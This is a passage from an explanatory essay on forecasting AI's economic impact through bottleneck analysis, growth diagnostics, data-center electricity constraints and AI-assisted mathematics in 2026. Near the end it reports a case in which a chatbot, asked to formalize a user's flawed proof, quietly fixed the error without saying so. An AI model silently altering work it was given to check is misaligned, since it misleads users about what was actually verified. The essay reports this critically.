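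| Tadepalli (assumed) | AI research tasks | 0–0.83 | 1.5–10.9× |

None of these figures measures σ between cognition and everything else in the process being forecast, which is the value the forecaster needs. Benjamin Jones suggests measuring it by breaking a real research project into small tasks, having AI or people deliberately do some of them better or worse, and recording how much the final result changes. Until someone does this for a given field, a forecaster should calculate the ceiling with σ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 and check whether the forecast holds in each case. Unlimited software adds less than 10 percent to GDP at all three values, even if the money spent on software moves to other inputs, so the uncertainty about σ hardly matters for that forecast.

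The choice of σ matters most for forecasts that AI will transform science quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive and physical research inputs with a σ of 1, and gives cognition a weight of 0.7 because labor receives about 70 percent of American research spending. A thousand times more cognition would then multiply research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, before any allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a σ of 0.5, the same weight and no extra physical inputs, more cognition could multiply research effort by at most about 3.3. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes a σ of 1, between scientists and computing, and notes that if scientists were harder to replace, it might be best to invest more in them. Much of the disagreement between these forecasts and Benjamin Jones's is about the value of σ. The evidence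 is thin but mostly favors a value below 1.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Even with the right σ, the cost share s can mislead because it changes. In Benjamin Jones's model, a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by s percent, but as machines improve, their tasks take a smaller share of the budget and further improvements matter less. If s starts at one third and σ is 0.5, machines a thousand times better make progress 2.2 times as fast, whereas keeping s fixed would give a figure of ten. The share can also grow as AI learns to do tasks that people do now. For the ceiling, s should therefore be the share of today's spending that goes to all the tasks AI could do by the forecast's deadline, including the salaries of the people who currently do them, because counting only today's spending on AI would make s far too low.

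Forecasters should also distinguish cost shares, which limit how much the rate of output can rise, from time shares, which limit how much sooner each unit can be finished. Suppose design takes 60 percent of a building firm's budget but only 20 percent of the time from contract to handover. If design became free and instant, and the firm kept building the same way and spent the savings on construction, it could put up to 2.5 times as many buildings for the same money. It would finish each building only 1.25 times as fast.

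Staff hours are a third measure, and often the easiest to collect. Tadepalli describes a list of 378 kinds of AI research work at Anthropic, each weighted by the staff time it takes. Such a list leaves out the cost of computing, so the share of hours that AI could take over will overstate the share of the budget that it could.

A more serious problem is that people can drop or redesign tasks. A low σ means that tasks on a given list can't replace each other, but the list can still change. Jones and Tonetti define their tasks broadly to avoid this problem. "Till the soil" has always been a task in farming, though the procedure has changed from hand tools to an ox and plow to a satellite-guided tractor. With narrower tasks, such as "feed the ox", the same history would look like a bottleneck that suddenly vanished. A ceiling is most reliable when any procedure would have to accomplish the tasks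 that remain.

The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence in which AI can do several consecutive steps, and finds that the share of steps AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effect. Suppose AI can do five steps out of ten. If the five are consecutive, a person hands over the work once and checks it once. If they alternate with human steps, the work changes hands after every step, and the handovers could use up much of the gain. Both versions have the same f, so they have the same ceiling under Amdahl's law. To avoid handovers, it can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if that step lies between two that AI does well.

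Finally, the formulas treat a task as an amount of work, but in many jobs the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on Kremer's model, in which the quality levels of all the tasks are multiplied together, by adding a worker who divides limited hours between the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

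*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between ten tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and total output is the product of the ten qualities. If a machine takes over five of the tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, so their quality doubles. Total output rises as long as the machine's work is more than half as good as the worker's was, and it rises 32-fold if the machine's work is just as good. That figure is absurd for most jobs, because nobody's work keeps improving in proportion to the hours spent on it, but a smaller effect of this kind is plausible.

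Freed time can raise a ceiling that looked fixed. In the earlier ten-task example of Kremer's model, the product could not exceed 50 percent of its full value while the tenth task stayed at 0.5. If the person doing that task had previously spent most of the day on the other nine, the extra time might raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, and the product would then reach 80 percent.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return from automating the others. A firm may therefore adopt nothing for years while AI improves steadily, and then automate several tasks at once. A forecaster who multiplies a ceiling by a smoothly rising adoption rate would miss both the delay and the sudden adoption.

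## Testing which constraint binds

A ceiling limits how much free cognition could improve an outcome, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of cognition is holding the outcome back now. Development economists face a similar problem, because a poor country usually lacks many things at once and its government can fix only a few. They choose which to fix using growth diagnostics, a method that also works for outcomes other than growth.

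### Growth diagnostics

In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador carried out most of the reforms that economists recommended, and then grew slowly. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that the reforms had removed many obstacles but missed the binding one. Their method starts with low private investment and works down a tree of possible causes:

- Finance costs too much.
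  - Foreign lenders charge a lot or refuse to lend.
  - Local finance works badly, because people save too little or banks are inefficient.
- Investment earns too little.
  - The country lacks something that investment needs, such as skills, roads or a good location.
  - Investors can't keep enough of what they earn, because of taxes, corruption, financial instability or competitors who copy them.

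At each fork, the analyst looks for evidence that rules out one branch. Brazil and El Salvador show why this evidence has to include prices.

| | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the 1990s, share of GDP | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Years of schooling | Low for Latin America | Low for Latin America |
| Gap between banks' lending and deposit rates | 11.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Extra pay for educated workers | Among the highest in Latin America | Below the regional average |

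More saving would have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador, although the first two rows look like the same problem, too little saving and too little education. Savings were scarce in Brazil, which was paying real interest rates of over 30 percent in 1998. Salvadoran banks had more money than local customers wanted to borrow, and were lending to firms in neighboring countries. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, attributes El Salvador's low investment to weak incentives for firms to find out which new products they could make at a profit.

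A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Rodrik notes that if savings are scarce, reforms that make investment more attractive will push interest rates even higher. Similarly, if managers already receive more analysis than they can read, AI that produces more analysis adds to their backlog.

### The four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned this reasoning into four tests. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, uses them to help choose its projects. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* adds the useful condition that a factor can bind only if its supply is low and demand for it is strong, since little use of a factor may just mean that nobody wants more.

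1. The factor's shadow price is high. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, have 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker, which looks like a shortage of education. But Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that they also earn 36 percent less than similar workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling. Something besides schooling must be keeping their pay down.
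2. Changes in the factor move the outcome. Salvadorans abroad began sending home far more money, which gave the country a new source of savings. Domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise, so savings were not the constraint.
3. People try to get around the constraint. A factory that buys its own diesel generator is paying extra for something the grid should supply, which suggests that power cuts were costing it even more.
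4. Those who need little of the factor do better. Economists call this the test of camels and hippos, because a place with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water. If businesses that use little electricity thrive while heavy users stagnate, electricity may be the constraint.

Any of these signs can mislead. Growth raises demand for electricity, so a shortage may be a result of growth rather than a limit on it. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, point out that Ethiopia and Tanzania grew quickly although most of their people had no electricity. Firms that need little of a scarce input may also thrive for reasons unrelated to the scarcity.

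The second test is often the most useful for cognition, because AI has already increased its supply. Among the software developers in the earlier example, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3, so a shortage of code was probably not the main limit on releases.

### When there is no market price

Market prices are a poor guide to which constraint binds when a government caps them or a supplier rations the product. Santos and Hani give the examples of ceilings on interest rates and subsidized electricity. Electricity can be cheap in a country that has power cuts every afternoon. McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed 55 growth diagnostics and found that over 40 percent identified electricity as a binding constraint, but that high electricity prices were not a reliable sign that it was.

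In such cases people give up something other than money, such as time, and a forecaster can sometimes estimate its value in dollars. Suppose a public hospital offers free scans after a six-week wait and a private clinic charges $400 for the same scan tomorrow. Avoiding the wait is worth at least $400 to patients who choose the clinic, and less than that to those who could afford the clinic but choose to wait.

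The same reasoning works for a firm. Suppose a new data center would earn $300 million a year after running costs but has to wait three years for a grid connection. Each year of waiting costs the owner $300 million. If the owner can instead generate power on site for $80 million a year more than grid power would cost, the center can open now, and an earlier connection is worth only $80 million a year. A workaround therefore shows that a constraint is real, but its extra cost limits how much removing the constraint is worth.

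A queue can make a resource look scarcer than it is, because applicants may join several queues for the same project and slow paperwork may lengthen the wait. A queue is better evidence of scarcity if people have to pay to stay in it. Rationing shows that people want more than they are getting, but not how much they would pay for it.

### Electricity for AI data centers

AI needs data centers, which need electricity. Suppose the outcome is the amount of data center capacity that opens each year in the area covered by PJM Interconnection, America's largest electricity market, which serves 66 million people.

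In August 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM's wholesale power costs were up 46 percent on the year, at $56.7 billion. Data centers accounted for only 9 percent of that total. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four of these auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Users with a small share of total costs can still raise prices sharply if their demand arrives when little capacity is left.

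The July 2026 auction for 2028/2029 capacity (PJM Interconnection, *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources*, 2026) also shows why a price can understate scarcity. The price hit its cap and the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026). Without the cap, the price might have gone higher. A high price normally ends a shortage by attracting new supply, but Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the current system fails to do this.

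In July, PJM's board proposed rationing power by cutting supply to data centers in some circumstances (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). In August, it asked federal regulators to approve an additional auction to fill its capacity shortfall. PJM estimates that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is about half of all the capacity it secured in July.

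Some of the high price may reflect bad planning rather than real scarcity. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts and so gains from finding fault with PJM's, but their argument matters to the forecast because PJM could correct a model in months, while new power plants take years.

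*Queued Up* (2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two years in 2008. These waits are for new power plants, not data centers, but they show how slowly supply can respond. Data center developers are bypassing the grid by generating power on site. SemiAnalysis sells a service that tracks their orders for generating equipment, so the practice must be fairly common.

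The other two tests are harder to apply. A forecaster who wants to know whether more electricity leads to more data centers would need a place where the supply changed for an unrelated reason, such as the closure of an aluminum smelter. For the camels and hippos test, the forecaster could compare sites for training large AI models, which can need a huge amount of power in one place, with smaller centers that answer users' questions and can be built wherever a little spare power is available. If electricity is the constraint, the smaller centers should be growing faster.

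Local opposition is a separate constraint. Some local councils in the United States have voted down proposed data centers. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. More grid power would not by itself change these votes, and on-site gas turbines could worsen complaints about pollution.

### Combining the signs

*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis 2022) explains that the four tests are Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability that a constraint binds and revises it with each sign. Growth diagnostics rarely include this calculation, though it takes only a minute.

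Suppose there are four plausible constraints and no reason to favor any of them, so each has a prior probability of 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that each sign is twice as likely to appear if the constraint binds (80 percent, say) as if it does not (40 percent). Each sign that appears then doubles the odds that the constraint binds.

| Independent signs found | Odds that the constraint binds | Probability |
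|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 3 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 16 to 3 | 84% |

The first row is for an analyst who has not yet looked. If the analyst looks for a sign and doesn't find it, the odds that the constraint binds should fall. With the figures above, the sign would be absent 20 percent of the time if the constraint binds and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, so its absence divides the odds by three. If the analyst finds three signs and the fourth is absent, the probability that the constraint binds is 47 percent, compared with 73 percent if the fourth has not yet been checked.

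The bigger danger is counting one fact several times. If all four signs are present but only two are independent, the probability is 57 percent rather than 84. In PJM's area, high capacity charges, residents' anger about their bills and some of the orders for on-site power could all result from the same planning errors, in which case they would be only one piece of evidence about scarcity.

When a constraint binds, its signs normally appear together because the constraint causes them all. Double counting happens when something else could also produce them together. Before adding a sign, the forecaster should ask how much more likely it is if the constraint binds than if it doesn't, given the signs already counted. For example, if on-site generation follows almost automatically from high prices, which have already been counted, it might multiply the odds that the constraint binds by 1.1 instead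 of 2.

The price of electricity and the workarounds are two signs that electricity is the binding constraint. If the signs are independent, the probability that it is rises from 25 to 57 percent. If planning errors explain both, the probability should rise to 40 percent at most. Either way, the evidence so far is too weak to forecast confidently that more power alone would lead to many more data centers.

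### Signs that thinking is the limit

Amodei proposes three signs that better thinking would speed up a field, and finds all of them in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more.

His first sign is that the same few people make many of the discoveries. If progress depended mainly on running enough experiments, success would be more evenly spread among laboratories. The pattern is reasonable evidence that skill matters, but early success also brings money, equipment and the best students, and some of these people may owe their later discoveries to those advantages.

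The second sign is that discoveries could have come years earlier. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that use. Part of that time went to collecting data, since biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not show by experiment that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Only the wait after the last necessary experiment is clear evidence of a shortage of ideas. Amodei also mentions discoveries that came late because other scientists would not support them, as with mRNA vaccines. Someone had already had those ideas, so the constraint was persuasion or funding.

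The third sign is that small projects with little money succeed. By the camels and hippos test, this suggests that funding is scarce, because projects that need little of it should then do relatively well. Amodei instead concludes that massive funding is not essential and ingenuity matters more. To decide between these readings, a forecaster needs the success rate per project and per dollar, including failures, which a list of famous successes doesn't provide. If well-funded projects do no better than small ones led by equally able people, money is probably not the constraint.

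These signs support Amodei's view that better thinking would help biology, but they don't support a figure as large as tenfold. They are also mostly evidence about the quality of thinking rather than the amount. If a few exceptional people make most of the discoveries, a million copies of an average researcher might add little.

### Objections to the method

Felipe and Usui's *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach* warns against applying the method indiscriminately. One objection is that the method treats investment as the key to growth, although a country can also grow in the short run by using its existing capital better. This is a good criticism of the growth diagnostics tree, but it matters less for AI forecasts, because the forecaster starts from a chosen outcome and a map of the steps to it.

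Aghion and Durlauf raise a harder problem, which is that the method fails when a factor lacks both supply and demand. A similar problem arises for the air force with 20 planes and exactly 30 pilots, where both shadow prices are zero even though adding a plane and a pilot together would add flights. A rural area with no doctors and no clinic may likewise show no sign of a shortage of either. The best remedy is to test two factors together when each seems useless without the other.

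Rodríguez asks why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. The creators of growth diagnostics seem to accept the point, since their reports often recommend working on several constraints. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* reports an average of 3.5 binding constraints per study. A finding that cognition binds therefore does not justify forecasting large gains from AI if two other factors bind almost as tightly.

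Dixit's criticism is that economists have no table showing how common each constraint is and how often it causes each symptom, whereas doctors can diagnose diseases because earlier research has established these figures. Hausmann and his colleagues agreed that a table would be better in theory than a tree, but kept the tree because it is easier to understand. MCC's list of 30 country studies could be a start. Governance was a binding constraint in 20 of them, transport in 16, energy in 14 and access to credit in only 2. However, these findings come from the method itself, so using them as priors would repeat any systematic errors in the method.

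Habermann and Padrutt also complain that the method is so flexible that the result depends on how the analyst carries it out. Rodrik answers such doubts by arguing that even an uncertain diagnosis improves the debate, because anyone who recommends a reform has to name the constraint it would relax and give evidence. That is enough for a policy discussion but not for a forecast, which someone will later score. Forecasters can reduce this dependence on the analyst by writing down, before looking at the data, which signs would count for and against each constraint.

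The tests describe the present, which is their most serious weakness for long-range forecasts. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco think that weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew and may have become the binding constraint. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict such changes. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by studying places where the present constraint is already gone. For example, to find out what might limit data centers once PJM has enough power, a forecaster could study what delays construction on a grid with power to spare.

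## When thinking was the limit, and what becomes the limit next

Mathematics became a test of the method in 2026, because AI greatly increased the amount of thinking available while little else in the field changed. Results followed quickly, as we would expect if a shortage of thinking had been holding the field back.

### Mathematics in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof.

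A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture held that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point must have an inverse overall. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had the AI model Claude Fable 5 working on the problem during the soccer World Cup final. He announced the counterexample the next day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that independent computer checks appeared the same day as the announcement.

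Two other projects used AI to check proofs that mathematicians already had. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Writing a proof this way is slow because it must include the steps that human authors skip as obvious. Anthropic had its Claude models write out a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the same kind of work on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names everyone who contributed.

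In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof took months of work guided by an expert.

| Result | Before AI | Time with AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Open for 80 years | No figure | One ran the model, two checked |
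| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Open for 87 years | Run on July 19, announced July 20 | One, and another who prompted the question |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Volunteers at work since 2024, with years to go | 11 days | One gave occasional instructions |
| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups | About 100 mathematicians wrote the original 15,000 pages | 24 days | 31 |
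| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Open for 167 years | Months | One |

The two computer-checked proofs overcame a shortage in the amount of thinking available. Mathematicians already had the ideas but lacked the labor to formalize them. Han (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that 15 people once spent six years formalizing a single theorem from the classification. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant thought it would be "hopeless" to get people to formalize the whole proof because it is so long, and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

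Han also shows how easily experts misjudge the pace once the constraint no longer binds. By August 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four of the classification's theorems, in about seven months and 994,000 lines of code. On September 3, Han reported that a team member thought the full classification was still a huge distance away. Much work did remain, since Axiom's version has 43.1 million lines, but Axiom announced it only 53 days after Han's report.

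The two disproofs needed better, or at least more persistent, thinking. OpenAI notes that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools its model used, but had not expected them to matter for a problem about points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman suggests that AI can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people without being overwhelmed. Persistence alone would probably not have been enough for the Jacobian conjecture. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients all had to cancel, which is far more conditions than such a polynomial normally has the degrees of freedom to satisfy. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

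### What these cases have in common

None of this work needed outside inputs beyond computing. A mathematician doesn't have to grow cells or wait for a shipment.

Checking an answer also took much less work than finding one. Anyone can confirm the Jacobian counterexample with a short calculation, which shows that the map meets the conjecture's condition everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. When checking is easy, people can run thousands of attempts and keep only the successes.

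Alpöge also didn't need a license or anyone else's permission to publish a polynomial, and no customer had to change suppliers before the result counted.

Benjamin Jones had singled out pure mathematics in 2025 as a field where large gains were possible. In his model, the gain depends most on the share of tasks that machines can take over, and in mathematics that share could be close to 100 percent. Other outcomes have some of these features but not all. Software, for example, needs few outside inputs, but a program may run correctly and still be something nobody wants, and the amount of code has grown much more than the number of releases.

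These features make large gains possible but don't guarantee them. The Jacobian conjecture remains open in two dimensions, although a two-dimensional counterexample would be just as easy to check. Lists of solved problems also leave out the failures. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and in October it released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Successes are clearly not rare, but forecasting how many of next year's open problems AI will solve also requires knowing how many were attempted.

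### Finding the next limit

When a constraint gives way, more work reaches the later steps, and one of them becomes the new limit. The forecaster can usually work out which one:

1. Express the capacity of each remaining step in the same unit, such as papers per month.
2. Estimate how much work will now arrive at each step. If half of all papers fail an early screening, for instance, only half the flow reaches the next step.
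3. Divide the flow by the capacity to get the step's load. The step with the highest load is the next limit if its load is above 1.

A step with a load below 1 can still cause delays, because work arrives irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time at a step, including waiting, is the working time divided by (1 − load). A one-hour task takes two hours on average at a load of 0.5, 10 hours at 0.9 and 20 hours at 0.95. A modest rise in the flow can therefore cause serious delays at a step that seems to have slack.

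arXiv shows how this works. AI made papers quicker to write, but each submission still goes to volunteer moderators. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and Boboris reports that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv doesn't publish its moderators' capacity, so suppose their load was 0.6 in 2024. They could then have handled about 34,300 papers a month. By September 2026 the load would have been 1.18, and the backlog would have grown by about 6,100 papers a month.

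An average can hide the most overloaded categories. Wen (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, notes that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. If that category's moderators also started at a load of 0.6, and their number stayed the same, their load would have reached at least 3.6. A forecaster who looked only at arXiv's total submissions would have expected trouble later than it came.

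On October 1 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Wen explains that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. The cap therefore rations moderation, the scarce input, rather than publication. But Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October.

A cap like this might have little effect. Suppose 32,000 people submit one paper each and 2,000 people submit four each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two removes 4,000 papers, or 10 percent. But the cap applies only to the person who submits, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. If half of the blocked papers return under a co-author's name, the cut is only 5 percent, and a small increase in first-time submitters would cancel it. One month is a weak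 test, though, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

If better tools let moderators keep up, readers will probably be the next limit. A researcher who can skim 100 abstracts a week will still skim about 100 when twice as many appear.

### Whether checking becomes the lasting limit

Moderation is one form of verification, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human verification is becoming the binding constraint on growth in general. In their account, the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially as computing and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on people's time and experience. AI can therefore do a growing amount of work that is too expensive for people to check.

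Suppose a firm has 1,000 hours a month for checking work, and each piece takes two hours to check. It can check 500 pieces a month, however many AI produces. If output rises from 500 to 5,000, the firm must leave 4,500 pieces unused or use them unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards using unchecked work, so that measured output rises while hidden errors accumulate.

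Catalini and colleagues' theory fits the early pattern of adoption well. People first used AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. The researchers also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. They don't think AI can simply check other AI, since models may share the same blind spots.

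Computer-checked proof is a hard test for this theory. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They answered four questions, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days before the proof appeared:

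- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people found that it did.
- Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

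Shared blind spots are a much smaller worry here, because the checkers are ordinary programs written by different people. Only the question about meaning needs human judgment, and it concerns one short statement rather than 17 million lines. By contrast, when Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers needed two months to find a serious gap in it.

The assumption that checking depends on human time therefore fails for formal proofs, because AI has written the formal versions that used to take people years. The theory is more convincing where nobody can state precisely what success would be, as with a good school timetable or a fair contract. To judge whether verification will limit an outcome, a forecaster should ask how much of success somebody could define precisely enough for a machine to test.

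Even in mathematics, an automatic check covers less than it may seem to. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the statement without checking the argument the user had supplied.

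Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's individual arguments, not that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate still has to check it.

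AI is also making written proofs faster to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. AI checking helps more with rejecting bad proofs than with accepting good ones, because a reported error is usually quick to confirm, while finding no errors is only weak evidence that a proof is correct.

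### From proof to understanding

With checking largely automated, the next limit in mathematics is how quickly people can understand the results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them, and the Riemann proof comes last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to that proof, written with the help of three AI systems. Its November 22 version still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, although machines had finished checking the whole proof a day earlier.

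Whether this matters to a forecast depends on the chosen outcome. Thinking limited the number of famous conjectures settled per year, and AI has eased that limit, but the gain in mathematics that people understand has so far been smaller. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and that AI weakens the proxy by producing proofs without the understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well as for proofs.

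Tao (2026) worries that quick solutions could even reduce understanding. In September, before the Navier–Stokes results, he wrote that a proof in that field would not radically change weather forecasting, for example, because engineers and scientists already know well what their simulations can do. Much of the problem's value lay in the advances people might make while trying to solve it, and a largely AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. The unit distance result is a more hopeful case. Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining the proof, and one of them, Thomas Bloom, gave a "moderated yes" when he asked himself whether people now understand the field better.

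### Ways round a bottleneck

A forecast that stops at the next limit will be too low if people find a way round it. They have four main ways of doing so, and each has a cost:

- Substitute something else for the scarce input. Lean can replace much of the time that referees spend on checking correctness, but somebody has to produce the formal proof first.
- Redesign the process so that it needs less of the scarce input. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. More agents would probably not have helped. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so that agents could see what to prove next.
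- Remove the step. Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That saved the time of writing one, but left the explaining to others.
- Move the work elsewhere. Authors who reach arXiv's cap can post on another site. This is often the quickest way, but it may only move the queue, and Boboris reports that other open repositories are also receiving sharply more submissions per author.

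For each way around a constraint, the forecaster should ask how long it would take, what it would cost and who would have to agree. People will put more effort into getting around a constraint with a high shadow price, so the tightest limits don't always last longest. Alpöge could himself decide to drop the readable paper, but authors who submit to arXiv can't drop moderation, however much it delays them.

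### Limits that give way and limits that don't

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around most limits, and the evidence from mathematics supports this view. The time needed to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem fell from years to 11 days. Coordination then became the obstacle, and a better platform removed it. Mathematicians also accepted the Riemann proof in a day, although human refereeing had looked like a fixed limit on how fast they could accept a long proof.

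But mathematics is unusually favorable, because all of these obstacles consisted of mental work. People also deal with the easiest limits first, so the ones that remain tend to be harder, and later successes are likely to come more slowly than the early ones suggest.

Some limits can't move because they are part of the outcome, like the playing time in Baumol's quintet. Human understanding similarly requires a person to spend time learning, though AI should help a great deal by writing better explanations. A forecaster can sometimes identify such limits by asking whether the people the outcome serves would accept a result produced without the limiting step. Most mathematicians would accept a theorem checked by Lean even if no referee had read it, but they would not accept that a theorem was understood if no person understood it.

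When it isn't clear whether a limit is permanent, a forecast can include both possibilities. Suppose a limit has a 30 percent chance of being permanent and, if it isn't, a 20 percent chance of giving way in each year that it still holds. The chance that it gives way within five years is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 47 percent, and within ten years it is 62 percent. Someone who shared Amodei's optimism and ruled out a permanent limit would get 67 percent for five years and 89 percent for ten.

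Most outcomes have several limits in a row. With two independent limits of this kind, the chance of overcoming both within five years is 22 percent, or 45 percent for the optimist. Even people who expect every limit to be overcome eventually should therefore expect slow progress where many limits remain after thinking is abundant.

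## Outcomes limited by law, liability and institutions

A company needs permission from many people to build a reactor or fly a new airliner, whereas a mathematician can publish a proof without any. Using AI to make the thinking easier may do little to persuade those people.

### Four large sectors

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, argued in 2023 that AI might change daily life and still leave productivity growth where it was. He asked what holds back each of four large sectors:

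- Housing: rules on land use in the big cities. He also notes that real estate agents still took nearly 6 percent of most sale prices, although he had expected the internet to end this.
- Energy: years of permits, lawsuits and public opposition for anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line.
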